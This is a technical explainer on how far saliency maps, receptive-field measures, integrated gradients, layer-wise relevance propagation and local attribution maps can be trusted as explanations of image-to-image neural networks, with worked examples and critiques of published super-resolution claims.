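# How far saliency maps, activation maximisation and box tests can be trusted as explanations of image-to-image neural networks

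## What is there to explain in a network that turns one image into another?

An image-to-image network is a neural network whose input and output are both images, or gridded fields such as weather maps. Biologists use them for segmentation, which gives every pixel a label. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) describes one trained on 30 electron-microscope pictures of fruit-fly nerve tissue to tell cell from membrane. Super-resolution networks turn a small, coarse photograph into a larger, sharper one. Meteorologists use image-to-image networks to fill gaps in radar coverage. GREMLIN, for example, estimates a radar map from satellite images. It is the running example in *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn, 2020).

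A network can produce good pictures for reasons its users would not endorse. Dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026), in *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, describe a clinician whose software outlines blood vessels. A network that follows the vessel's continuous shape will fail on different patients than one that relies on local brightness, and the clinician cannot tell from an accuracy score which cue the network uses.

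People who want to know what a network relies on usually use one of three methods. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each input pixel for its influence on a chosen part of the output, computed by passing gradients or similar quantities backwards through the network. In a box test, the user replaces a patch of the input and measures how the chosen part of the output changes. Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a chosen unit or output as large as possible. Much of this toolkit comes from work on image classifiers, which return one label for a whole picture, and applying it to networks that output images raises problems that classifiers do not have.

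### How the networks work

The basic operation is convolution. A small grid of weights, the kernel, usually 3×3, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, and a layer with many kernels produces many feature maps, or channels. The network then usually applies a nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets every negative value to zero.

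Most image-to-image networks arrange these layers as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder alternates convolutions with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, halving the width and height. After a few rounds, one cell of a feature map represents a large area of the picture. The coarsest layer, the bottleneck, has around 1,024 feature maps in the standard U-Net, according to the survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025). The decoder then enlarges the maps step by step to the size of the output.

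Pooling discards fine positional detail, which is important for drawing boundaries. Ronneberger and colleagues addressed this in the U-Net by adding skip connections, which copy the encoder's feature map at each resolution and attach it to the decoder's map as extra channels. This gives the decoder both coarse context and fine detail. A final 1×1 convolution turns the 64 numbers at each pixel into one score per class.

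### The user has to choose a target

A classifier outputs a short list of class scores, and the obvious one to explain is the score of the winning class, which explanation software uses by default. An image-to-image network outputs thousands of numbers. The older method that the U-Net beat on the nerve-tissue task ran a classifier separately for every pixel, on the patch around that pixel. A U-Net classifies all the pixels in one pass, but it still gives a separate answer for each, and each answer may rest on different evidence.

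The user therefore has to name a target region, the output pixel or patch whose value they want to explain. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn warn that if the user doesn't name one, the analysis typically runs without an error, treats the output image as a list of class probabilities, and returns a meaningless heatmap.

A patch also needs a number to summarise it, and the choice of number determines what the map explains. Average brightness is easy to use but a poor choice for super-resolution because, as Gu and Dong (2020) point out in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, the brightness of an output pixel mostly follows the brightness of the input at the same place. A map made for average brightness would mainly show that bright pixels come from bright pixels. Gu and Dong instead summarise a 16×16 patch by a score for how much edge and texture it contains, and their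 local attribution maps trace that score back to the input. For a segmentation network, the user must also choose which class score to explain.

### The Jacobian, and why "the whole output" is a bad target

The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Its entry in row i and column j, ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which output pixel yᵢ changes when input pixel xⱼ changes slightly. For a network that takes and returns single-channel images of 256×256 pixels, the Jacobian has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. Because the network is not linear, these entries differ from one input image to the next.

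One row holds the influence of every input pixel on one output pixel and, displayed as an image, is that output pixel's plain gradient map. One column holds the influence of one input pixel on every output pixel. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, describe the related projective field, the set of units to which one unit sends its output.

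Backpropagation, the standard procedure for passing gradients back through a network, can compute one row of the table without the others. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) set the gradient to 1 at one output pixel and to 0 at all the others, then run one backward pass, which gives that pixel's row. Setting the gradient to 1 at every output pixel instead gives the sum of all the rows, which is the gradient of the total output.

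That sum can go badly wrong. Take the simplest edge detector, in which each output is the difference between two neighbouring inputs: yᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. With five inputs and four outputs, the Jacobian and its column sums are:

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

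Each output depends on two inputs. Each interior input affects two outputs, raising one by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so the interior terms cancel when the outputs are added and the total is x₄ − x₀. A saliency map for the total output is therefore blank except at the two ends.

Any single convolution has the same problem as an edge detector. The gradient of its summed output is the same at every interior pixel and equals the sum of the kernel's weights. A sharpening kernel whose weights add up to 1 gives a uniform grey map, which is as uninformative as a blank one. In a deep network with ReLUs, the cancellation is usually partial and varies with the image. This is arguably worse, because the map then has some structure and looks like an explanation.

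Cancellation can also affect patches. Gu and Dong's printed formula for their edge score adds up differences between neighbouring output pixels without specifying whether the differences keep their signs. If they do, the values inside the patch cancel, as in the table. Taking absolute values helps, but not where the brightness only rises, because the absolute differences there still add up to the last value minus the first. The safe remedies are to explain one output pixel at a time, or to take the absolute value of each Jacobian entry before adding up the rows, which requires one backward pass per output pixel.

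### How far an output pixel can see

Many entries of the Jacobian are zero by construction, because an output pixel can depend only on input pixels that have a path to it through the network. These input pixels are its theoretical receptive field. *Segmenting Low-Contrast XCTs of Concrete* (2026) works through a small example with a 3×3 convolution, a 2×2 pooling and a 2×2 upsampling. The output pixel comes from one pooled cell, which comes from a 2×2 block of convolution results, which in turn comes from 4×4 input pixels.

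For a single chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width r of the field from each layer's kernel width k and stride s, the stride being the step between neighbouring kernel positions:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

The strides multiply, so pooling widens the receptive field much faster than extra convolutions do. *MeltwaterBench* (2025), a benchmark for mapping surface meltwater, calculates the field for a U-Net with four poolings. It starts from a width of 4 cells at the bottleneck, adds 2 for every 3×3 convolution and doubles at every pooling, which gives 8, 16, 20, 40, 44, 88, 92, 184 and finally 188 pixels. When a network has several paths, the path with the widest reach sets the size of the field, so adding skip connections to an encoder-decoder doesn't change it. Designers can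 vary the field widely. In *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024) built ten U-Nets of about 31 million parameters each, with fields from 54 to 570 pixels wide.

No change to an input pixel outside an output pixel's theoretical field, however large, can alter that output. The derivative of the output with respect to that input is exactly zero, as *Block-coordinate Plug-And-Play Methods with Armijo-like line-search for Image Restoration* (2026) states formally. Any explanation can be checked against this limit. For example, a gradient map with nonzero values outside the field contains a bug. The limit can also explain why a network fails. *Efficient identification of critical regions via Flow Matching-based Monte Carlo initialization* (2025) describes a U-Net for lattices of magnetic spins that underestimated long-range order on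 lattices larger than those it was trained on. Its field was 39×39, so no output could depend on anything more than about 19 sites away.

In Gu and Dong's comparison of super-resolution networks, receptive fields range from 17×17 to 703×703 pixels. They cover the entire image if a network contains global pooling or non-local attention, which connect distant parts of the image directly, so for these networks the receptive field doesn't rule out any input pixels.

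Input positions within the theoretical receptive field influence the output very unevenly. Luo and colleagues introduced the effective receptive field, the part of the theoretical field that has a non-negligible effect, and explained the unevenness by counting paths from input to output. In a stack of four one-dimensional convolutions of width 2, with all weights equal to 1, the five input positions in reach have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the output, so the middle three have 14 of the 16 paths. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number. The effective field is therefore a smaller share of the theoretical field in deeper networks of this sort.

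The derivation assumes simple or random weights, which trained networks don't have, so their effective fields have to be measured. In a segmentation network for street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels, Luo and colleagues found an effective field about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn found that influence became more concentrated during training in GREMLIN, although they show this for only one image and one output pixel. The effective field can also vary within a single image, as *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) found in a network that imitates a smoothing filter. For a point away from any edge, the field grew with the strength of the smoothing and mostly stopped at the object's boundary, while for a point on a strong edge it stayed small at every strength.

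The measured size of the effective receptive field also depends on the cut-off chosen. Luo and colleagues count a pixel if its gradient exceeds 4.55% of the gradient at the centre. The term "effective receptive field" can also confuse readers, because Le and Borji use it for what most other researchers call the theoretical receptive field.

### Sensitivity, dependence and need

"What does the network use?" runs together three questions with different answers:

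- What is the output sensitive to? That is, which small changes to this input would move the target most?
- What does the output depend on in this image? That is, which parts of the input account for the value the network actually gave?
- What information does the task require? That is, what would any network have to see in order to do the job well?

A pixel can account for an output's value even if the output is insensitive to small changes in that pixel and the task does not require it. For example, let y = min(x₁, 1) + 10x₂, and let the image have x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, so that y = 1. The gradient is 0 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so the output is sensitive only to x₂. But the value of 1 comes entirely from x₁, because setting x₁ to zero reduces y to zero. Now suppose that a third pixel, x₃, always has the same value as x₁. A new network that never sees x₁ could do just as well with x₃, so the task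 does not require x₁.

Plain gradient maps measure sensitivity, as do effective receptive fields, which use the same derivatives. Box tests try to measure dependence, and the more elaborate saliency methods try to as well, with varying success. Neither kind of method can establish what information the task requires, because both examine a single trained network. Establishing that requires training new networks with less information and measuring how much worse they do.

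Dos Santos Silva and Comin did both kinds of work on blood vessels, using microscope images of mouse cortex and photographs of the human retina. They trained 160 variants of a U-Net with different kernels, spacings and pooling, and found that the effective field levelled off at around 20 pixels, even when the theoretical field was much larger. They then trained the network from scratch on square patches of different sizes. On the microscope images, performance stopped improving at 32×32 pixels, which fits the measured field quite well. On the retinal photographs, performance never levelled off, although the effective field was no larger.

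Dos Santos Silva and Comin say the reason is unclear but suspect the retina's overall layout, in which vessels of a given size sit in predictable places. It also seems possible that many faint influences from beyond the cut-off add up to something useful. The experiment may also overstate how wide a view the task needs, because small patches have a lot of border, where a pixel loses its surroundings on one side. They also found the opposite mismatch. When they removed the pooling layers, the effective field shrank but segmentation hardly got worse, so the original network had been using context it could do without.

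## What does a saliency map of such a network measure?

Let T be the number the user wants to explain, either the value of one output pixel or a score for a patch. Some saliency methods measure T's sensitivity to the input pixels x₁, x₂ and so on, while others try to measure its dependence on them, so two correctly computed maps of the same output pixel can look quite different.

### The plain gradient map and SmoothGrad

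The plain gradient map gives pixel j the score

∂T/∂xⱼ

To make a saliency map, the user runs the network on the image, computes T, and runs one backward pass from T to the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps for image classifiers, where T was a class score. The procedure is the same for an image-to-image network, except that the user computes T from the target region.

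A positive score means that making the pixel slightly brighter would raise T, and a negative score means it would lower T. Many heatmaps show only the absolute value, which hides the sign. For that reason, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) left absolute-value maps out of its comparison.

Plain gradient maps often look speckled, with very different scores at neighbouring pixels. *SmoothGrad* (2017) offers a simple remedy, which is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this n times with fresh noise, and average the results:

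(1/n) Σₖ ∂T/∂xⱼ, with the k-th derivative taken at x + noiseₖ

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the maps are sharper when the standard deviation of the noise is 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the averaging makes the explanation somewhat less precise, because the result describes a neighbourhood of images instead of the one image the user asked about.

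These works apply SmoothGrad to classifiers and favour it mostly because its maps look cleaner to people, but a clean map can still be unfaithful to the network. Gu and Dong reject the method for super-resolution because noise in the input ruins the output, so the averaged gradients would describe how the network behaves on images it cannot restore.

### From sensitivity to contribution

A derivative is a rate, and users often want an amount. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts an investor's future capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. But if the investor put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the total and the second only 500. Gradient times input gives these contributions. Its score for pixel j is

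xⱼ × ∂T/∂xⱼ

Multiplying by the pixel value always gives a black pixel a score of 0, because its value is 0, even if it belongs to the dark line that the network is tracing. Gu and Dong raise the related objection that the scores change when the whole picture gets brighter, even though its edges remain.

Neither method handles saturation, which occurs when the output has stopped responding to a pixel that helped to produce it, like x₁ in the earlier example of min(x₁, 1) + 10x₂. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a single-input example, y = min(1, x), which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the plain gradient and gradient times input are both 0. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is large enough to push x below 1.

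Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x. The score for pixel j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂xⱼ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points 2α. The derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output. On a real network, the user replaces the integral with an average over points on the path, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

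The scores always add up to T(x) − T(x′), the target's value for the image minus its value for the baseline. This property, called completeness, is a good check on whether the code works and the steps are small enough. But it fixes only the total, which depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example is 1.5 instead of 0, the output is flat along the whole path and integrated gradients gives 0 too.

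The path also affects how much of the score each pixel receives. Take T = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. On the straight path x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Another method moves the pixels from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each pixel ½. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. They argue for the straight path because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the network or an effect of altering the images.

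### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) hands the target's value back through the network one layer at a time. It begins by giving the target pixel a relevance equal to its own value and every other output pixel a relevance of 0. Under the most common rule, ε-LRP, unit i in one layer then receives from the units j in the next layer

rᵢ = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ / (Σₖ zⱼₖ + bⱼ ± ε)] × rⱼ

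The contribution of unit i to unit j, zⱼᵢ, is the activation of unit i times the weight between them. The bias bⱼ is a constant that unit j adds to its input, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero and has the same sign as the sum before it. If unit j received 3 from one unit and 1 from another and has no bias, the first unit gets three quarters of j's relevance. The saliency map is the relevance that reaches the input pixels.

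*Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the principle behind LRP as conservation, meaning that the relevance leaving a layer should equal the relevance entering it. The ε rule satisfies this only approximately, because biases absorb some of the relevance and ε absorbs some where contributions are weak or contradict one another.

ε-LRP looks like a different kind of method from the gradient, but in many networks it isn't. Ancona and colleagues prove that if ReLUs are the only nonlinear functions in the network, ε-LRP gives the same map as gradient times input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reach the same result by another route. A user who computes both maps for such a network and finds that they agree has learned nothing from the agreement.

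ε-LRP therefore also fails to solve saturation in these networks, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with solving it. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU outputs 0 when x = 2, so all the relevance goes to the bias of 1 and none to x. With other nonlinear functions, ε-LRP differs from the gradient, but its maps are not always better. On small classifiers of handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP maps stopped making sense with sigmoid or softplus functions because the relevance was concentrated on a few pixels.

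Other LRP rules give different maps, so an LRP map means little unless its maker names the rule. The αβ rule shares out positive and negative contributions separately, and one common setting ignores the negative ones. Such rules are open to another objection from Sundararajan and colleagues, that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. For example, min(1, x) is equal to x − ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2, the output of the second form receives 2 directly from x and −1 from the ReLU, so a rule that ignores negative contributions gives x a relevance of 1. The same rule gives x a relevance of 0 when the function is in its first form.

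### A case where the gradient is an exact account

In one family of image-to-image networks the gradient explains the output without any approximation. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, studied denoisers, which take a noisy photograph and return a clean one. In a denoiser made of convolutions and ReLUs, the input image determines which ReLUs are on and which are off. For a given on–off pattern, only multiplications and additions remain, and the whole network reduces to

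F(x) = Ax + b

where A is the Jacobian at x and b collects the effects of all the additive constants. Mohan and colleagues removed the constants from every layer. That leaves b = 0, and output pixel i is simply

yᵢ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + …

Row i of the Jacobian is the plain gradient saliency map for output pixel i. In this network, it is also the filter that produced that pixel, and gradient times input gives each input pixel's exact contribution to that output pixel's value.

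The differences between methods also disappear. Halving the image's brightness halves the output of a network without biases and leaves its Jacobian unchanged. The gradient is therefore constant along the straight path from a black image to the real one, so integrated gradients with a black baseline equals gradient times input. ε-LRP also equals gradient times input.

Mohan and colleagues displayed the filters for several pixels at three noise levels. The weights in each filter add up to 1, so the network computes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, although a few weights are negative. In smooth areas the filter spreads out, and near an edge it stays on the same side as the pixel. The filters also widen as the noise increases, as expected, since averaging away more noise takes more pixels. Four different network designs, including a U-Net, behaved this way.

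The widening is another reason to be wary of SmoothGrad. Its recommended noise has a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 50 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For a denoiser, the averaged map would probably show a wider filter than the one the network applied to the image being examined.

The full Jacobian also contains information that no single row contains. Mohan and colleagues analysed it with a singular value decomposition, which breaks the Jacobian into separate patterns and gives the factor by which the network scales each one. On ten photographs, most of the factors were close to zero, so the network was discarding nearly everything in the noisy image except a small set of patterns, which resembled features of the clean picture. The effective number of patterns was roughly inversely proportional to the noise level.

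Even in this case, which is about as good as a saliency map gets, a row of the Jacobian shows how the network combined the pixels but not what in the image led it to combine them that way, because the filter itself depends on the image. The function min(x₁, x₂) is a simple example, and it needs no biases, since it equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 its Jacobian is (1, 0), and the weighted sum 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1 gives the exact output. But setting x₂ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, because the second pixel helps to determine which filter applies even though it has no weight in the filter. The same could easily happen in a denoiser. Pixels on the far side of an edge may get almost no weight in the average, although without them there would be no edge and the filter would have spread further.

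Ordinary denoisers keep their biases, which leaves the term b unexplained. Mohan and colleagues measured its size on 100 small patches. It was small at the noise levels used in training but grew explosively beyond them, where the denoising also failed. The gradient therefore describes an ordinary denoiser fairly well at the training noise levels, but poorly outside them. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the bias-free design to a modern U-Net, so some current networks have the exact property, though they remain a special case.

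### Local attribution maps

Gu and Dong's local attribution map adapts integrated gradients to super-resolution, with a different target, baseline and path. The target is the edge score of a 16×16 output patch, for the reason given earlier. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network F on the small input image and compute the edge score D of the chosen output patch.
2. Blur the input with a Gaussian kernel of width σ. The blurred image is the baseline.
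3. Make a series of images γ₀, γ₁, …, γₘ that runs from the blurred input to the sharp one, by narrowing the kernel step by step until its width is zero. About 100 steps are enough.
4. For each image in the series, run the network, compute D and pass the gradient back to the input. Multiply each pixel's gradient by the amount that the pixel changed since the previous image.
5. Add up the products for each pixel.

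In symbols, the score of pixel j is

Σₖ ∂D(F(γₖ))/∂γₖⱼ × (γₖⱼ − γₖ₋₁,ⱼ)

The completeness check requires the scores to add up to D for the sharp input minus D for the blurred one. Gu and Dong's printed version of the sum reverses the difference in the last bracket, which changes the sign of every score. Code that follows the printed formula would therefore fail the check, although Gu and Dong's pictures would look the same because they show absolute values.

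They chose a blurred baseline over a black one because fading a picture towards black only dims its edges, whereas blurring removes the fine detail and keeps the colours and overall brightness. They also avoided the straight path between the blurred and sharp images, because mixtures of the two contain artefacts that natural pictures lack. In their plots, the edge score climbs steeply over part of the blurring path and is nearly flat elsewhere. Super-resolution networks therefore saturate, and a plain gradient taken at the sharp image can miss most of the change.

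With a blurred image as the baseline, the map can only show influences from parts of the input that contain fine detail. Blurring leaves a flat area unchanged, so every pixel there scores zero whatever its gradient. Gu and Dong conclude that networks draw on regular stripes and grids more readily than on people or animals, but the method is biased towards this result because blurring changes such patterns a great deal. Comparing different networks on the same image is safer, because the blurring is the same for all of them.

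Gu and Dong tested the method on 150 images, chosen from more than 30,000 crops of 256×256 pixels because networks did badly on them on average and their results varied widely. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the output with the true picture in decibels; a higher value is better. The chosen images average 20.87 dB, compared with 24.12 and 28.59 dB for the two collections they came from.

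### The diffusion index

To turn the width of a map into a number, Gu and Dong borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every pixel has the same score and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. The diffusion index is

DI = (1 − G) × 100

where G is the Gini coefficient of the absolute scores. If a map spreads its scores evenly over some of the pixels and gives the rest zero, the DI is the percentage of pixels that share the scores. On an input of 64×64 pixels, a DI of 0.8 is what an even spread over 33 pixels would give, and a DI of 18.6 corresponds to about 760 pixels.

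The index does not depend on where the pixels are. A block of 400 pixels around the target gives the same DI as 400 pixels scattered over the whole picture, so a high DI does not by itself show that a network uses distant information. The index also does not depend on sign, so a pixel that lowers the edge score counts as much as one that raises it.

Gu and Dong's figures for ten networks, arranged here by DI, are:

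| Network | Type | DI | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | plain convolutions | 0.8 | 20.30 |
| CARN | residual | 1.8 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | residual | 3.0 | 20.96 |
| MSRN | residual | 3.2 | 21.39 |
| RFDN | global pooling | 13.2 | 21.40 |
| RNAN | non-local attention | 13.2 | 21.91 |
| RRDBNet | residual | 13.4 | 20.96 |
| IMDN | global pooling | 14.6 | 21.23 |
| RCAN | global pooling | 16.6 | 22.20 |
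| SAN | non-local attention | 18.6 | 22.55 |

A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to that block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The table suggests that networks with wider maps tend to restore images better. Gu and Dong tested this on 48 networks and found a correlation above 0.8 between the logarithm of the DI and restoration quality, whether they measured quality by PSNR or by a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. They conclude that networks do better when they use information from more pixels.

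A correlation of 0.8 is high, and in a straight-line fit it accounts for about 64% of the variation in quality. But 30 of the 48 networks are versions of just two designs, FSRCNN and EDSR, at different depths and widths. A bigger network usually restores images better for several reasons, and a deeper one also has a wider receptive field, so the correlation could arise even if the extra pixels contributed nothing. The p-values that Gu and Dong report (below 10⁻¹²) don't rule this out, since they are calculated as if the 48 networks were independent. The choice of test images may also inflate the correlation, because the networks' results on these images were already far apart.

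The ten networks in the table fit the conclusion less well. CARN has a DI of 1.8 and beats RRDBNet, whose DI is 13.4, by 0.31 dB. The rank correlation between DI and PSNR is 0.65 across all ten networks, but about zero without the weakest (FSRCNN) and the two strongest (RCAN and SAN). The link seems to come mainly from the gap between the smallest networks and the best ones, though seven networks are very few and dropping the extremes usually weakens a correlation.

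Gu and Dong themselves give an example in which SAN and another network, DRLN, have wide maps but restore the wrong texture. They also suggest that IMDN, RFDN and RNAN outperform RRDBNet with a similar DI because these networks use the information more efficiently. That is plausible, but it means that something other than width accounts for their better performance.

### The wide map as a selling point

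Papers that introduce a super-resolution network now often include a local attribution map, and they usually present a wider map as an advantage. Many of these networks are transformers, whose attention layers let each position use information directly from others, and their designers want to show that this extra reach has an effect.

Some of the claims are only about reach. *Emulating Self-attention with Convolution for Efficient Image Super-Resolution* (2025) replaces most of the attention layers with convolutions and cites the widest map and highest DI in its comparison as evidence that the network can still relate distant parts of the image. *Rank-Factorized Implicit Neural Bias* (2026) cites a larger map and a higher DI as confirmation of the effect of larger attention windows, the areas within which positions can use information from one another. *SP-MoMamba* (2026) reports DIs of 45.5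 and 48.2 on two images and infers greater use of distant information.

A map can support a claim like this if the reader looks at where the marked pixels are and doesn't rely on the DI. One or two images are still weak evidence, since Gu and Dong found that the DI varies greatly from picture to picture. *CATANet* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by showing the map of the same network with and without its new attention module. If the map widens when the module is added, the module is the likely cause.

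Other papers go further and attribute better pictures to the wide map. *UCAN* (2026) says that information from a broader area leads to better super-resolution. *CUST* (2026) reports a DI of 13.92 against 8.11 for a rival design on a single patch, and takes this to show that its network effectively uses a broader range of information for high-quality restoration. *MRI super-resolution reconstruction using efficient diffusion probabilistic model with residual shifting* (2025) makes a similar claim about medical scans. It compares a network containing transformer blocks with a plain U-Net version. The transformer version scored better on three quality measures, but the difference in PSNR was not statistically significant. Replacing the blocks changes much more than the width of the map, so the improvement could have other causes.

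The method cannot show whether the pixels it marks as important help the network produce a correct picture, because it does not use the true picture. A network that draws stripes in the wrong direction can get the same edge score as one that draws them correctly, and the map will mark the pixels that caused the error as important. To find out whether a part of the input helps, one has to measure its effect on the error. *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) did this and found that using more of the input can make the result worse.

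*HIMOSA* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses causal effect maps and local attribution maps to reach opposite conclusions about the value of using a wider area of the image. It presents a super-resolution network for satellite and aerial images, also called HIMOSA, that saves computation by ignoring most positions in its larger attention windows. The main text uses causal effect maps to criticise a rival network, ATD-light, which draws on a wider area but mostly to its detriment. The supplement presents HIMOSA's own wider local attribution map and higher DI as evidence that it makes better use of meaningful context. A wider map alone can't support that claim if, as the paper argues of ATD-light, using a wider area can be harmful.

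HIMOSA's average lead over its best rival on the main test set is also small, at 0.06 dB. Liu and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the amount of information used matters little within the range they tried. When they reduced the share of positions that the network keeps in its largest windows from one in eight to one in sixteen, PSNR stayed at 30.80 dB on one set of images and fell from 30.83 to 30.80 dB on another. *CUST* gave similar results. Five versions, with windows ranging from 10–16 to 16–22 pixels wide, all scored between 26.60 and 26.64 dB.

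*DACESR* (2026) uses local attribution maps to compare several networks on images with different kinds of damage. SwinIR, a transformer, uses more pixels but often produces cluttered textures, while DVMSR consistently uses the fewest and produces clear ones. *DACESR* concludes that using more pixels does not necessarily give a better picture. This conclusion also rests on a few examples, but they are enough to undermine a general rule that it does.

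*MultiAltitudeSR* (2026) puts the method to a more suitable use. Its network sharpens photographs that drones take of farmland from different heights, and the analysis is meant to show how much ground the network draws on. Instead of the DI, it uses the radius of the circle around the centre of the map that contains half of the total score. The average radius falls from 15.3 pixels at a height of 20 metres to 5.4 pixels at 70 metres. Each pixel covers more ground from higher up, so the radius on the ground changes much less. It is about 23% larger at 70 metres if the ground covered by a pixel grows in proportion to height. *MultiAltitudeSR* takes this as a sign that the network adapts to altitude. A simpler explanation may be that crop rows and other details also shrink in the picture as the drone climbs. The method only marks places that blurring changes, so the map could contract with these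 details even if the network did nothing different.

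## When does a saliency map mislead?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency maps of an image classifier look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network or training data. A map can therefore look convincing without containing any information about the network. Even a map that does depend on the network misleads a user who takes it to answer a question the method does not address.

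### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They compute a map for a trained network, replace the weights of its last layer with random numbers, and compute the map again. They then randomise the earlier layers one by one, from last to first, recomputing the map each time, until the whole network is random. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned. In another version of the test, they train one network on correct labels and one on shuffled labels, and compare their maps.

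All their networks were classifiers, trained on photographs, handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The plain gradient map changed substantially, and so did Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap built from a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed the test because its maps stayed nearly the same whatever they scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

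Part of this result came from a bug in the code, which kept both kinds of map identical when the scrambling reached the early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but guided backpropagation also failed in their own run. Its map did not change when they scrambled the last layer, which determines the class.

In maps made with gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values would not have noticed this change. Gu and Dong's pictures of local attribution maps also show absolute values, so they could hide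 such a change too.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks may have caused the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. The two maps would then agree even if the method works.

To avoid this, they designed classification tasks with a known correct map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one classifier to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the class. In their examples, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlight the relevant object, and their maps differ from those of a random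 network.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, but they don't show that the method can be trusted. The networks that Yona and Greenfeld compare differ in their early layers as well as their late ones, so the maps could differ even if guided backpropagation ignored the late layers. The evidence also consists of example maps, on tasks built to make the difference visible. On an ordinary task, a user still can't tell whether a plausible outline comes from the training or from the picture.

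Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that two ways of judging saliency maps of classifiers conflict. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do badly on the test that randomises the classifier's weights, but they are better than gradient-based methods at finding patches that lower the classifier's output when blurred. Binder and colleagues give two main reasons why the randomisation test may be unfair.

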